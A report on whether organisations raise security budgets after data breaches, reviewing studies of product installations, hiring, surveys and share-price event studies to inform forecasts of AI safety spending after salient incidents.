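# Do security budgets follow breaches, and what that predicts for AI safety spending

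## What has to be forecast, and why a breach could change a budget

Every organisation that runs on computers has to decide how much to spend on protecting them. The money pays for staff, software and outside services, and the benefit is mostly break-ins that never happen. Security specialists have long suspected that companies delay this spending until after a breach. Gordon, Loeb and colleagues (2015) call this a wait-and-see approach in *Reducing the Challenges to Making Cybersecurity Investments in the Private Sector*, a study for the US Department of Homeland Security. Companies that build artificial intelligence face a similar decision about how much to spend on keeping their systems from causing harm, as do the governments that pay for testing and research. There have been many hacks but few AI accidents on a comparable scale, so the history of security budgets is a natural place to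 look for a forecast of AI safety spending.

This report needs two forecasts of AI safety spending, one if a salient incident happens and one if none does. A salient incident is one that gets wide public attention and that people blame on an identifiable company or technology. Neither forecast is much use alone. Suppose, with invented figures, that a developer spends $100 million on safety this year and would have raised that by 40% a year anyway. An accident adds $30 million at once, and that addition then halves each year. After two years, the budget is $203.5 million, of which $196 million would have been spent without the accident and $7.5 million is due to it. Someone who only compared the budget before and after would wrongly attribute the whole increase to the accident.

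The example depends on two quantities. Baseline growth is the rise in spending that would have happened without the incident. The half-life of the response is the time the extra spending takes to fall by half. A forecast that assumes no incident must still allow for warnings, which are credible news of a danger that has not yet harmed the organisation hearing it, because a frightening report may also raise spending.

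### What counts as spending

A security budget is what an organisation spends in a year on staff, products and services that protect its computer systems and data. A breach occurs when someone gains unauthorised access to those systems or data. This includes ransomware attacks, in which intruders lock up files and demand payment, but not failed attacks.

AI safety spending is the money, staff and computing power used to prevent AI systems from causing harm. It includes testing, monitoring, safeguards against misuse, and alignment research, which tries to make systems do what their makers intend. An AI incident is an event in which an AI system directly or indirectly causes harm. A chatbot giving a customer dangerous medical advice counts, even if no intruder is involved.

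Some spending is hard to classify. Protecting a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained system) from theft secures data and also prevents misuse, so it could belong in the security budget or the safety budget. Training a model to follow instructions reliably makes it both safer and easier to sell. A forecaster can classify such items either way but has to do so consistently, or reclassifying them will look like a change in policy.

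Even with the labels fixed, spending can rise on one measure and fall on another. One measure is total spending. A second is its share of the parent budget. For security, that is usually the information technology budget, and executives interviewed by Gordon and colleagues gave shares from 3% to 12%. For an AI developer, the parent budget might be all research and development, including computing power. A third measure is the share of the spending that goes to substantive work, which fixes the weakness, rather than symbolic work, which manages appearances or legal exposure.

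A company might have a technology budget of $100 million and spend $8 million of it on security, including $6 million on substantive work. After a breach, the technology budget might grow to $150 million and security spending to $10 million, with the extra $2 million all going to lawyers and certificates. Total security spending would have risen by 25%, but its share of the parent budget would have fallen from 8% to under 7%, and the substantive share of security spending from 75% to 60%. The company could truthfully report that it spends more on security, even though critics could point to the fall in both shares. The share of the parent budget matters especially for AI, because a safety team can double in size while the company quadruples.

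### Two ways of isolating a response

A hacked company's security budget would probably have grown anyway, so researchers have to estimate how much it would have grown without the breach. A difference-in-differences comparison bases that estimate on similar companies that were not attacked. *The Impact of Ransomware Attacks on Security Portfolios* (Hajizada, Etgar Itzhaki and colleagues, 2026) matched 102 American organisations that suffered ransomware attacks in 2019 or 2020 with 102 others of similar size in the same line of business. The study measured how many of five standard security functions, such as detecting an attack or recovering from one, each organisation had products for, not how much it spent. Between 2018 and 2022, the average rose from 1.54 to 2.42 among the attacked organisations, a gain of 0.88, and from 1.51 to 1.93 among the others, a gain of 0.42. The difference is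 0.46 (0.47 in the paper's regression), about half of what a simple before-and-after comparison would have attributed to the attacks. This estimate is sound only if the two groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount, which two snapshots four years apart cannot test. Spillover, a change at one firm caused by an incident at another, also biases the estimate. If an attack scares firms in the comparison group into buying protection, the method understates the effect.

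Event studies use share prices instead. The researcher uses some months of trading before the news to estimate how a company's shares normally move with the market, then calculates the return expected around the announcement. The abnormal return is the actual return minus the expected one. Suppose a share normally moves 1.2% for every 1% move in the market. On the day the company admits a breach, the market falls 1% and the share falls 3%. The expected return was −1.2%, so the abnormal return is −1.8%, a loss of $180 million for a company worth $10 billion. One company's figure could be due to chance or another announcement that day, so researchers average the figures for many companies. The average measures what investors thought, at the time, the breaches would cost the owners. It leaves out customers' losses. This matters for budgets, though indirectly, because the owners' loss is the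 part that a profit-seeking firm has a reason to prevent.

### How a loss turns into a budget

The standard account of that reason comes from Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*. A firm has some information to protect. Let v be the chance that an attack succeeds against the protection already in place, and let L be the loss from a successful attack multiplied by the chance that anyone attacks at all. If the firm spends a further z dollars, the chance of success drops from v to S(z, v). The firm picks z to make the following sum as small as possible:

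S(z, v) × L + z

The sum is the remaining expected loss plus the cost of reducing it. Each dollar lowers S by less than the dollar before, so the firm should stop spending when one more dollar would prevent exactly one dollar of expected loss.

One of the forms that Gordon and Loeb study is S = v/(αz + 1), where α measures how much protection a dollar buys. Setting the derivative of the sum to zero gives (αz + 1)² = αvL, and hence

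z* = (√(αvL) − 1)/α

If α is 0.00001 per dollar, the first $100,000 of spending halves the chance of a successful attack. With that α and L = $5 million, the best amount to spend depends on what the firm believes about v.

| Firm's estimate of v | Expected loss with no further spending | Best further spending | Chance that an attack still succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | $100,000 | nothing | 2% |
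| 0.20 | $1,000,000 | $216,000 | 6.3% |
| 0.30 | $1,500,000 | $287,000 | 7.7% |
| 0.57 | $2,850,000 | $434,000 | 10.7% |

A firm that raises its estimate of v from 0.2 to 0.3 after a breach should increase z, its spending on top of existing protection, by a third. To justify doubling z, the estimate would have to nearly triple, because z grows roughly with the square root of the risk. If the existing protection costs $1 million a year, the revision from 0.2 to 0.3 raises the whole security budget by only about 6%. Large jumps come from firms that thought they were nearly safe. A firm that put v at 0.02 and learns that it is 0.2 goes from no additional spending to $216,000.

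If a firm learns nothing from a breach, v stays the same and so does z. A breach changes the firm's estimate of v only if the firm was unsure of it. Suppose the firm thought there was a two-thirds chance that v was 0.1 and a one-third chance that it was 0.4, which averages to 0.2. If an attack then succeeds, Bayes' rule reverses those odds, so 0.4 now has the two-thirds chance and the average rises to 0.3. A firm that had been certain v was 0.2 would still put it at 0.2 after the breach, so in this model it has no reason to change its budget. How much spending should respond to a breach therefore depends on how uncertain the firm was about v beforehand.

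Gordon and Loeb also proved that, for the two families of breach function they examined, the best z never exceeds 1/e, or about 37%, of the expected loss with no further spending. For the formula above, the ceiling is 25%. The 37% limit became the best-known part of the model, but it does not hold for all breach functions. In *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment*, Willemson constructed functions that satisfy all of the original assumptions and for which the best z is close to 50% of the expected loss. When he dropped one technical condition on the smoothness of the curve, it could be arbitrarily close to 100%. A firm that spends a small part of its expected loss is therefore not necessarily careless, but 37% is not a useful benchmark for any particular firm without some evidence about its breach function.

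A breach could justify either more or less spending on protecting the information involved. In Gordon and Loeb's other family of functions, S = v^(αz + 1), very exposed information is very expensive to protect. With the same α and an L of $400,000, further spending pays only when v is between about 0.1 and 0.7. A firm that learned from a breach that its v was 0.8 should therefore spend no more on protecting that information and put the money elsewhere. This case is extreme but plausible, since a secret that hundreds of people already know may be impossible to protect.

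The model covers a single period and a firm that cares only about average outcomes, and Gordon and Loeb explicitly exclude catastrophic losses. These limits will matter for AI. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) uses a cost formula mathematically identical to one of theirs and also excludes catastrophic risks.

The model also leaves out losses to anyone other than the firm, and this omission probably matters more for budgets. Ross Anderson argued in *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001) that we should expect trouble when the party able to protect a system is not the one that suffers if it fails. In *Security Economics*, a later retrospective, he recalls that people often date the field from that paper. One of his examples, taken from the economist Hal Varian, is that home computer owners might happily pay $100 for software that protects them from attack, but would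 hardly pay $1 to stop attackers from using their machines against Amazon or Microsoft.

Economists call this kind of cost an externality because it falls on people other than the firm whose choice caused it. In the worked example, suppose that a successful attack costs outsiders another $5 million. The best amount to spend at v = 0.2, given everyone's losses, is $347,000, but the firm considers only its own losses and spends $216,000. Even after a breach raises its estimate of v to 0.3, the firm spends less than the $347,000 it should have been spending before. The executives Gordon and colleagues interviewed gave externalities little if any consideration.

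Anderson's other well-known case, about cash machines, complicates the claim that such firms underspend. In the United States, a bank that disputed a customer's complaint about a withdrawal had to prove the customer wrong. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, the customer had to prove the bank wrong, which was close to impossible. Banks in those three countries grew careless and suffered widespread fraud, even though they had spent more on security than the American banks, because they spent it less effectively. A forecast of total spending would have made the less secure banks look safer, which is a good reason to keep the substantive share as a separate measure.

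### Four explanations of a rise

A company's security budget could rise after a breach for at least four reasons, and how long the rise should last depends on the reason.

The company may have learned its true risk, moving its estimate from 0.2 to 0.3. Since the new estimate does not expire, the higher spending should last. But a temporary rise may also be sensible if attacks come in bursts. *A stochastic Gordon-Loeb model for optimal cybersecurity investment under clustered attacks* (Callegaro, Fontana and colleagues, 2025) models attacks that arrive over time. If they arrive independently at a known rate, an attack gives the company no new information, and the best plan ignores it. If they come in bursts, as when criminals all exploit a newly discovered flaw, each attack makes another more likely for a while, so the best level of spending rises during the burst and then eases.

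With the parameters that Callegaro and colleagues chose for illustration, the expected excess of attacks after a burst halves in about six weeks, so such bursts could not explain a budget that declines over three years. For a firm starting with no added protection, reacting to bursts beat a fixed plan based on the correct average attack rate by only 0.6% at most. In their model, a repelled attack changes spending as much as a breach does.

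The other qualification is that a breach may bring spending forward rather than add to it. A firm that is unsure whether some protection is worth its price can gain by waiting, as an investor can by holding an option. Gordon and colleagues use this to explain why it can be rational to delay spending until a breach settles the doubt. Their example is the retailer Target, which discovered a major breach in December 2013 and then told investors that it would speed up a previously planned investment of about $100 million in chip-enabled cards and card readers. Spending brought forward in this way raises one year's budget but reduces a later one, so it will look like new spending in a study that ends too early.

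A breach can also change a budget by drawing attention to security, even if nobody learns anything new. The directors already knew the risk but had other things to discuss. After the breach they discuss security and approve what the head of security asked for last year, and then a merger or a bad quarter takes over the agenda. Spending rises and then drifts back, a pattern researchers have also looked for after floods and other disasters. From outside, this is hard to distinguish from a sensible response to a burst of attacks that has ended. One test would be whether spending falls while the attacks continue.

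Outside pressure raises L. When customers threaten to leave, a court awards damages, or a regulator demands a security programme and regular audits, some of the loss that used to fall on other people falls on the firm. The firm then spends more even if its estimate of v has not changed. In the worked example, raising L from $5 million to $7.5 million has the same effect as raising v from 0.2 to 0.3. The higher spending should last as long as the pressure does, so if the pressure is an order with an end date, the budget should drop at about that date. Symbolic spending is also most likely under outside pressure, because an auditor can check a document more easily than a defence.

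Finally, the rise may be only the cost of recovering from the breach. The company hires investigators, replaces machines, writes to its customers and sets up a call centre, none of which changes z. Spending should jump once and return to its old path, usually within a year or so. Some of it may never appear in the security budget if the accountants book it as a legal expense or a one-off charge.

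These explanations can all be true of the same company, and spending in the first year after a breach does little to distinguish them, because each of them raises it. Spending in later years helps, as does knowing what the money bought. For AI, the behaviour of other firms is perhaps the most useful clue, because all the other developers would hear about one developer's accident. Rivals with the same weakness can learn from a breach elsewhere, be frightened by it, or come under the same new law, but they have no reason to pay for the breached company's repairs.

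## Measuring how breached firms change their security spending

Companies seldom publish their security budgets, so researchers studying how a breach changes spending count things that cost money, such as installed products, job adverts and technical staff, or ask managers about their plans. Forecasters have to infer the change in the budget from these measures.

### What attacked organisations install

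Hajizada and colleagues, whose ransomware comparison estimated the effect of an attack at 0.47 of a security function, also counted products in the three ways shown in the table. The core categories are firewalls, login controls, protection for laptops and other devices, and software that collects and analyses security alerts.

| Average per organisation | Attacked, 2018 | Attacked, 2022 | Others, 2018 | Others, 2022 | Estimated effect of the attack |
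|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product categories covered, out of 12 | 1.87 | 4.31 | 2.01 | 3.59 | +0.86 |
| Core categories covered, out of 4 | 1.31 | 1.91 | 1.41 | 1.37 | +0.64 |
| Security products in total | 2.43 | 6.51 | 2.46 | 5.11 | +1.51 |

Between 2018 and 2022, the attacked organisations filled gaps in their basic protection, while those that were not attacked covered no more of the core categories than before. This suggests that the attacked organisations made a substantive response. But an organisation can install a product and then configure it badly or ignore its alerts, and the product counts don't include prices, so they don't measure spending.

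The estimated rise in total products is not small, but it is too imprecise to be statistically significant. Its standard error is 0.93, so the data are consistent with anything from a slight fall to a rise of about 3.3 products. They therefore do not show that attacked organisations broadened their protection without buying more products overall. Hajizada and colleagues give this measure less weight because it includes duplicates, such as several firewalls.

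Among the organisations that escaped attack, the average number of security products doubled in four years, from 2.46 to 5.11. This isn't a usable estimate of baseline growth, because the 2022 edition of the commercial database behind the study had wider coverage and a new classification of products. Suppose a firm ran the same five products throughout, and the database captured half of them in 2018 and all of them in 2022. The firm would appear to have gone from 2.5 products to 5 without buying anything. Some of the recorded changes are too large to be believable as purchases. For vendors that sell in at least two categories, the average count in the comparison group went from 1.04 to 7.25, and Hajizada and colleagues think wider coverage probably explains jumps of this kind.

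Subtracting one group's change from the other's removes the problem only if the wider coverage added the same number of products to both groups. That is plausible for organisations of similar size in the same line of business, so the estimated effects in the last column can still be valid even though the trend itself is useless for forecasting.

The study also found, on weaker evidence, that attacked organisations moved towards the largest vendors and those with the broadest product ranges. The attacked group began with fewer products from the broad vendors (0.76 against 1.04) and ended level with the comparison group, so it may just have caught up. The calculation also added 0.01 to every count before taking logarithms, which treats a move from no products to one as a hundredfold increase. The average count of products from the five largest vendors in 2022, 7.57, is higher than the average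 count of all security products, 6.51, so the two figures cannot come from the same tally.

### Whom they hire

Job adverts are dated, so they can show more closely when a company decides to spend. Bana, Brynjolfsson and colleagues, in *Human Capital Acquisition in Response to Data Breaches*, started with about 200 million adverts posted online in the United States between 2010 and 2020. In a 2022 working paper, they compared 1,435 organisations that had disclosed a breach with 87,628 that had not. They used only each organisation's first breach and looked at the six months before and after its disclosure.

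Over the whole period, a breached organisation advertised at least one cybersecurity job in about a quarter of months. Disclosing a breach raised the chance of advertising in a given month by 2.1 percentage points relative to the comparison group. The rise was 1.3 points in the first three months and 3.4 points in the next three. Advertising in the two groups had not diverged significantly in the quarter before disclosure. It was not possible to check for earlier divergence in the ransomware study.

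The raw increase in adverts overstates the response to a breach. Breached organisations posted 3.7 cybersecurity adverts a month before the breach and 4.9 after it, a rise of 31%, but their adverts for all jobs rose by 26% over the same months. After allowing for the comparison group and general trends, Bana and colleagues found an increase of 0.4 cybersecurity adverts a month, which is about 11% of the pre-breach number and roughly a third of the raw increase.

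Two further tests make it less likely that the result is a coincidence. Breaches had no effect on adverts for unrelated jobs. The chance of advertising a cybersecurity job rose by 3.6 percentage points after hacks and card fraud, but did not rise after the loss of a laptop or paper files.

The amounts are small. The journal version of the research, published in 2025, again found a rise of about two points and valued the extra demand at about $62,000 a year in wages for the average breached firm. That is probably less than one experienced security analyst earns, and it also covers public relations and legal staff.

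Those other staff matter because a company can respond to a breach by managing its reputation. Bana and colleagues treat hiring cybersecurity staff as a substantive response and hiring lawyers and publicists as a relatively symbolic one. In the working paper, the chance of advertising a legal or public relations job also rose by 2.1 percentage points, though the number of such adverts did not rise significantly. Both kinds of hiring were strongest in the second quarter after disclosure. In the journal version, firms often recruited public relations staff before cybersecurity staff. A company that wanted to calm its customers first might hire in this order, but publicists may also be quicker to find.

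Sorting by occupation separates the two responses only crudely. The cybersecurity group includes database administrators and systems analysts, some of whom do little security work. And a lawyer might persuade a company to stop collecting data it cannot protect, which would reduce the risk more than another analyst would.

Publicity about a breach seems to push firms towards hiring for cybersecurity more than for legal and public relations work. Bana and colleagues measured how far news coverage and Google searches about each breach jumped in the month of disclosure compared with the previous six months. After breaches with a large jump in news coverage, the chance that a firm advertised a cybersecurity job rose by 6.6 percentage points, while the chance for legal and public relations jobs did not change significantly. After breaches with a large jump in searches, the rise for cybersecurity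 jobs was 6.0 points, again with no significant change for legal and public relations jobs. After breaches that attracted little attention, both kinds of hiring rose slightly.

The difficulty is that reporters cover bad breaches more than minor ones, and a bad breach gives a company more to repair and learn. Bana and colleagues found almost no correlation between news coverage and the number of stolen records (0.09), but only after excluding the 21 breaches that exposed more than a million records. Those breaches are the most likely to fall in the highly visible group and could account for a good part of its larger response. Job adverts also can't show whether the new staff, or any spending that a regulator later compels, made the next breach less likely.

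Evidence from Britain supports the idea that firms respond more to serious breaches. In the government's annual security survey, firms report what their most disruptive incident cost and what they did about it. Among 496 responses from 2018 to 2020, the odds that a firm had increased its security spending rose by a factor of about 1.27 with each step up a twelve-step cost scale, which ran from under £100 to £5 million or more. The factor was about 1.69 when an outsider, such as a customer or the police, had discovered the incident, compared with 1.12 when the firm had found it itself.

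A firm that hears of its own breach from a customer also learns that its detection failed, so in Gordon and Loeb's model it has reason to raise its estimate of v further. But the evidence for this difference is thin. The estimate is −0.41 with a standard error of 0.24, which is significant at the 5% level only if the researcher rules out an effect in the opposite direction beforehand. Every firm in the analysis had reported an incident, so the results help predict which firms react but don't show how much a breach adds to spending.

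### Where the money comes from

A company that hires more security staff may cut something else to pay for them. In *Impact of Data Breach on IT Investment*, Wang, Peng and colleagues (2024) matched breached firms with similar firms and compared how the two groups changed. Breached firms increased their IT investment intensity but reduced their new technology investment. Drawing on research on organisations, Wang and colleagues explain that firms try to improve after a failure, but also become conservative under threat and avoid unfamiliar projects. Firms with a strong culture of quality raised their investment intensity more, and firms that valued innovation highly cut new investment less.

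Intensity normally means spending relative to something else, such as sales, so it can rise because sales have fallen. If spending itself rose, the two results together suggest that breached firms spend more on the systems they already have and postpone new ones. Security's share of the technology budget could then grow with a much smaller rise in the total budget.

Data on American hospitals give a more direct measure of technology budgets. In *Do hospital data breaches affect health information technology investment?*, Lee, Kim and Choi used annual survey data from 2017 to 2019, with 482 observations of breached hospitals and 6,269 of others. After matching hospitals on size, finances and other characteristics, they found that breached hospitals had 66% more technology staff on the payroll and 57% more outsourced technology staff. Puzzlingly, technology operating and capital expenses did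 not differ significantly.

A hospital could hardly add two-thirds to its technology staff without raising its operating expenses, which normally include staff pay. A likelier explanation is that the breached hospitals already differed from the others. Before matching, they had about twice as many beds and more than twice as many technology staff, and matching can only correct for differences that researchers have measured. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that they did not compare the same hospitals before and after a breach. An earlier study by two of them, which did use a difference-in-differences design on California hospitals, found only a long-run association. The 66% figure is therefore weak evidence of how hospitals respond to a breach.

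The absence of a rise in expenses is also weak evidence, because the estimate is too uncertain to detect even a considerable increase in security spending. If security takes 3% to 12% of the technology budget, as in the interviews by Gordon and colleagues, a hospital that increased its security budget by 20% would increase its technology spending by only 0.6% to 2.4%. The estimated change in operating expenses is a 12% fall, with a 95% range from a 28% fall to a 9% rise.

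A company might also find the money by cutting research and development. Rana, Singh and colleagues (2025) studied 355 listed American companies between 2004 and 2024. In the two to five years after a breach became public, research and development spending fell by about 3 cents per dollar of sales, compared with an average of 11 cents across the sample. The fall was larger in high-technology firms, and service firms largely avoided it.

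A cut of more than a quarter would be an extraordinary response to a breach, and there are reasons to doubt it. The companies made 928 disclosures, an average of 2.6 each, so a year that follows one breach may come just before another. The model that allows for differences between firms also implies, implausibly, that an ordinary manufacturer with average marketing costs would cut research and development by about 23 cents per dollar of sales, twice what the average company spends on it. Still, if firms make a cut of any size, a forecaster who uses shares of a parent budget needs to allow for it.

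### What managers say they will do

Journalists most often quote figures from surveys. IBM's annual report on the cost of data breaches, based on research by the Ponemon Institute, gives the share of breached organisations that plan to increase their security spending. The share was 51% in IBM (2023), 63% in IBM (2024), 49% in IBM (2025) and 64% in IBM (2026).

| Report year | Organisations studied | Average cost of a breach | Share planning to spend more on security |
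|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 553 | $4.45 million | 51% |
| 2024 | 604 | $4.88 million | 63% |
| 2025 | 600 | $4.44 million | 49% |
| 2026 | 602 | $4.99 million | 64% |

These are intentions, and IBM sells security products. The organisations also change from year to year, so the series does not show whether any organisation's plans reached its budget. A random sample of about 600 organisations would have a sampling error of around four points either way, too small to explain swings of 12 to 15 points. But Ponemon's respondents may not resemble a random sample, and a change in who takes part could move the figure considerably.

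The two right-hand columns rank the four years in the same order. The costlier breaches were in a given year, the more organisations planned to increase spending. One would expect this from the British evidence on cost, but four observations would match this way by chance one time in 24.

A more basic problem is that IBM's series has no comparison group. ASIS International's *Cybersecurity Budget Growth Slows but Doesn’t Stall* covers a 2023 survey of 550 heads of security by the research firm IANS and the recruiter Artico Search. Of those surveyed, 37% had flat or falling budgets, which implies that up to 63% had growing ones, whether or not they had suffered a breach. In the same year, a smaller share of breached organisations, 51%, told Ponemon that they planned an increase. A forecaster cannot treat that 51% as an effect of breaches when so many budgets were growing anyway. Nor does the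 lower figure show that breaches discourage spending, because the two surveys covered different kinds of organisation and used different questions. IBM's separate survey in May 2026 does not help, since it was about news of AI hacking abilities.

In the IANS and Artico survey, 80% of the security heads whose budgets had grown said the main cause was something other than the usual annual changes. The examples were a security incident, a repositioning of the company and a major disruption in the industry. The figure combines all of these, so it is not the share of increases that followed a breach.

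The UK Government's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* is a useful check because the government does not sell security products. Of the 1,026 businesses that had identified a breach or attack in the previous year, only 19% said they had needed new measures to protect against future incidents. The figure was 35% among large businesses. The survey also counts failed attacks, such as phishing emails that nobody fell for. The median business put the cost of its most disruptive incident at £0, so most of these firms had little reason to change their budgets.

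On a different question in the same survey, 61% of businesses took some action to prevent future incidents, most often changes to staffing or training, according to a summary by the law firm Alston & Bird. Reminding employees not to click on links counts as action, though it costs almost nothing. The share of businesses that responded to incidents is therefore a fifth or three-fifths, depending on the question's wording, and neither figure measures how much they spent.

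### Errors that push the estimates up or down

Many firms do not disclose their breaches, which affects every comparison between breached and unbreached firms. In the British survey, only 40% of businesses reported their most disruptive incident to anyone outside the organisation. The comparison groups therefore probably include some firms with undisclosed breaches. If a fifth of the comparison group in the ransomware study had been attacked without disclosing it, and had responded like the firms known to have been attacked, the true effect would be 0.59 of a security function instead of the estimated 0.47.

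Secrecy also affects which breaches researchers can study. American laws require companies to disclose many thefts of personal data, and large ransomware attacks are hard to hide. The breaches that researchers can see are probably more serious than average, so the response to them will be larger than to a typical breach. This matters less for a forecast about salient incidents, which are public by definition.

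Job adverts are also an imperfect measure. One advert can fill several posts or none, and a company that retrains its staff or hires a contractor may not advertise, which would make the response look too small. Bana and colleagues doubt that outsourcing hides much of it, because a firm that outsources still needs someone with security skills to manage the contractor. When they counted adverts for any job that asked for such skills, the increase was 1.6 points, slightly less than for cybersecurity jobs. Adverts can also overstate the response. If a company dismisses its head of security after a breach and advertises for a replacement, the advert looks like extra demand even though the size of the team has not changed.

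Repair costs can also be mistaken for investment in security. Suppose a company with a security budget of $10 million spends $12 million in the year of a breach, including $1.5 million on investigators and replacement machines. Its total security spending has risen by 20%, but its spending on protection has risen by only 5%. The British survey asks about these things separately. Alongside the 19% of businesses that needed new measures, 16% needed extra staff time to deal with the incident and 6% had other repair or recovery costs. The hospital study's data don't allow this distinction, and Lee and colleagues attribute the additional staff to recovery from breaches. The problem affects the ransomware study less, because its second snapshot comes well after most organisations would have finished their repairs.

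Estimates of what a breach cost are rough too, which weakens any finding that costlier breaches lead to more spending. The UK Government's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026 technical report* warns that its figures are perceived estimates, not audited valuations. Interviews for the survey found that most organisations do not prioritise tracking these costs. A manager who has just won a larger budget may also remember the breach as more expensive than it was.

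### How large the response is

The ransomware and hiring studies have the best comparison groups. Their results can be compared as percentages of what the breached organisations would have had without a breach. The conversions below use the averages and standard errors from the two studies.

| Measure | Study | Time since the breach | Increase due to the breach | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
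| Security functions covered | Hajizada and colleagues | About two to three years | 24% | 7% to 41% |
| Security products in total | Hajizada and colleagues | About two to three years | 30% | −6% to 67% |
| Chance of advertising a cybersecurity job in a given month | Bana and colleagues | Up to six months | 8% | Above zero |
| Number of cybersecurity adverts | Bana and colleagues | Up to six months | 11% | Not calculated |

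None of these figures measures the change in a security budget. A 24% increase in the functions covered would raise the budget by less than 24% if the new products were cheap, and by more if they needed extra staff. Job adverts measure recruitment, so an 11% rise in adverts adds much less than 11% to the size of a team within six months. The wage estimate suggests an even smaller response. For a company that spends $3 million a year on security, an extra $62,000 is about 2%, and part of that goes to lawyers and publicists.

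A defensible forecast is that an organisation whose breach becomes public will, at some point in the first three years, increase its security budget by 2% to 30% relative to what it would otherwise have spent. A reasonable single figure is 10%. The range includes the 6% increase calculated with Gordon and Loeb's formula for a firm that raised its estimate of v from 0.2 to 0.3. The upper part of the range suits breaches that are expensive, widely reported or discovered by outsiders. Some companies will go well beyond it, particularly those that had almost no protection before, but these studies don't support a forecast that a typical breached company will double its security budget. For the far more numerous incidents that cost little and never become public, the best estimate is an increase close to zero.

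## Measuring what a breach costs shareholders

In Gordon and Loeb's model, a firm spends on security only to avoid its own losses. For a listed company, the fall in its share price after a breach is the broadest estimate of those losses, because it reflects what investors expect repairs, lawsuits and lost customers to cost in total. If the fall is usually small, shareholders have little reason to demand a larger security budget, and the increases that researchers have found must be due more to other pressures.

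### One breach through an event study

On 19 December 2013 the retailer Target announced that intruders had taken personal information about almost 70 million customers. Its shares fell by 2.2% that day, a loss of about $890 million, according to Kamiya, Kang and colleagues (2018) in *What is the Impact of Successful Cyberattacks on Target Firms?* These figures don't account for how the shares would have moved that day without the announcement, which an event study tries to estimate.

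For the estimation window, the period of normal trading before the breach, Muktadir-Al-Mukit and Ali (2025), in *The Dynamics of Stock Market Responses Following the Cyber-Attacks News*, use 250 trading days ending 50 days before the news, so that it cannot overlap with the event. Besides the market's movement, their expected return allows for differences in return between small and large companies, and between companies with high and low book values relative to their share prices. The simplest version uses only the market, and a regression over those days supplies α and β:

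expected return = α + β × market return

The cumulative abnormal return is the sum of the daily abnormal returns over the event window, which is often three days. The window includes the day before the announcement in case the news leaked, and the day after in case the news came out when the market had closed. Suppose that α is zero and β is 0.8 for Target. The figures in this table are invented, except for the 2.2% fall.

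| Day | Market return | Expected return | Actual return | Abnormal return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the announcement | +0.5% | +0.4% | +0.1% | −0.3% |
| Announcement | −0.5% | −0.4% | −2.2% | −1.8% |
| After the announcement | +1.0% | +0.8% | +1.2% | +0.4% |
| Cumulative | | | | −1.7% |

For a company worth $40.5 billion, a cumulative abnormal return of −1.7% is a loss of about $690 million, which is $200 million less than the raw fall. But one company's result could easily be chance. If Target's abnormal returns had a standard deviation of 1.2% a day, their sum over three ordinary days would have a standard deviation of about 2.1%.

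### Two studies of the same decade

Muktadir-Al-Mukit and Ali studied 776 cyberattacks on American listed companies between 2012 and 2022. The average abnormal return was −0.15% on the day of the news and −0.30% over three days. Both falls were statistically significant, but the fall over 11 days was not.

They convert these percentages to losses of $309 million on the day and $619 million over three days by multiplying the average fall by the companies' average market value, $206 billion. This method overstates the average loss if smaller companies' shares fall by a larger percentage, which seems to be the case in their data. After attacks with prominent coverage, the smaller half of the companies lost 0.79% and the larger half 0.06%.

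If a company worth $1 billion loses 0.79% of its value and another worth $411 billion loses 0.06%, their losses are about $8 million and $247 million, an average of about $127 million. Multiplying their average value by their average percentage loss would instead give $876 million. The $619 million is therefore a poor guide to what a typical breach costs.

*Reassessing the market impact of cyber incidents*, by Maréchal, Celeny and colleagues, covers 167 incidents at 73 North American companies over the same years. The average three-day fall was larger, at 0.89%, or 0.74% after allowing for the market and the two other factors, but they concluded that it was not statistically significant.

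The disagreement is about the standard error, which measures how much an average would vary by chance. The t-statistic is the average divided by its standard error, and researchers usually call a result significant if it is above about 2 or below about -2. Maréchal and colleagues argue that earlier studies underestimated their standard errors in two ways.

One problem in measuring the cost of a breach is that the news makes share prices more volatile, in both directions. Suppose that 100 breached companies fall by 0.45% on average. If their abnormal returns normally have a standard deviation of 1.5%, the standard error is 0.15% and the t-statistic is −3. If the news doubles the standard deviation to 3%, the t-statistic is only −1.5. A researcher who uses the volatility from the calm period before the breach will mistake random variation for a reaction.

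Companies' returns are also correlated. An attack on one bank may lower the shares of other banks, so two falls may partly reflect the same news. With n companies and an average correlation of r, the correction multiplies the standard error by √(1 + (n − 1)r). Even a small r matters when n is large. In the main comparison, with 48 companies and an average correlation of 0.012, the standard error rises by 25%.

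With the three-factor benchmark, the t-statistic for those companies was −2.6 uncorrected, −2.1 after correcting for correlation, and −1.2 after also correcting for volatility. The volatility correction therefore accounts for most of the change. The correlation correction is probably too severe, because it suits events that happen on the same day, while one retailer's breach in 2014 and another's in 2021, for example, have no trading days in common.

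Muktadir-Al-Mukit and Ali seem to have avoided the volatility problem. Their t-statistic of −2.22 follows from the spread of returns during the event windows, 3.8%, which already includes any volatility the news caused. Correlation between the incidents' returns could still overturn the result. With 776 incidents, an average correlation of only 0.0004 would mean the result was no longer significant at the usual threshold. Returns around incidents on different dates are probably less correlated than that, unless many of the reports concerned the same attack.

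Both studies are consistent with an average loss of a few tenths of a percent, although their conclusions suggest more disagreement. The first implies a 95% range of 0.03% to 0.57% for the average loss. The second, even before its corrections, allows for anything from no loss to a loss of about 1.5%.

Older research generally found larger falls in share prices. *The Economic Impact of DeFi Crime Events on Decentralized Autonomous Organizations (DAOs)* (2025) summarises a review of 19 studies that reported falls of 0.8% to 2.3%. A later meta-analysis of 63 studies, covering 20,936 announcements, also found a significant fall, which varied with the type of breach, the country and the size of the company. Pooling studies reduces chance error, but it doesn't correct standard errors that the original studies underestimated. Journals may also have been more willing to publish studies that found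 a reaction.

### Which breaches cost the most

Maréchal and colleagues did find larger losses in two groups. Incidents they classed as data breaches cost companies 1.3% on average, and health companies lost 5.2%. These results need more caution than the overall average, because the regressions behind them do not include the corrections that made that average insignificant. The data-breach figure is significant only at the 10% level in the full sample, and the regression included 11 types of incident, so one such result could be expected by chance. The health figure is not significant in the main regression, but it is significant in a simpler one that considers only a company's sector.

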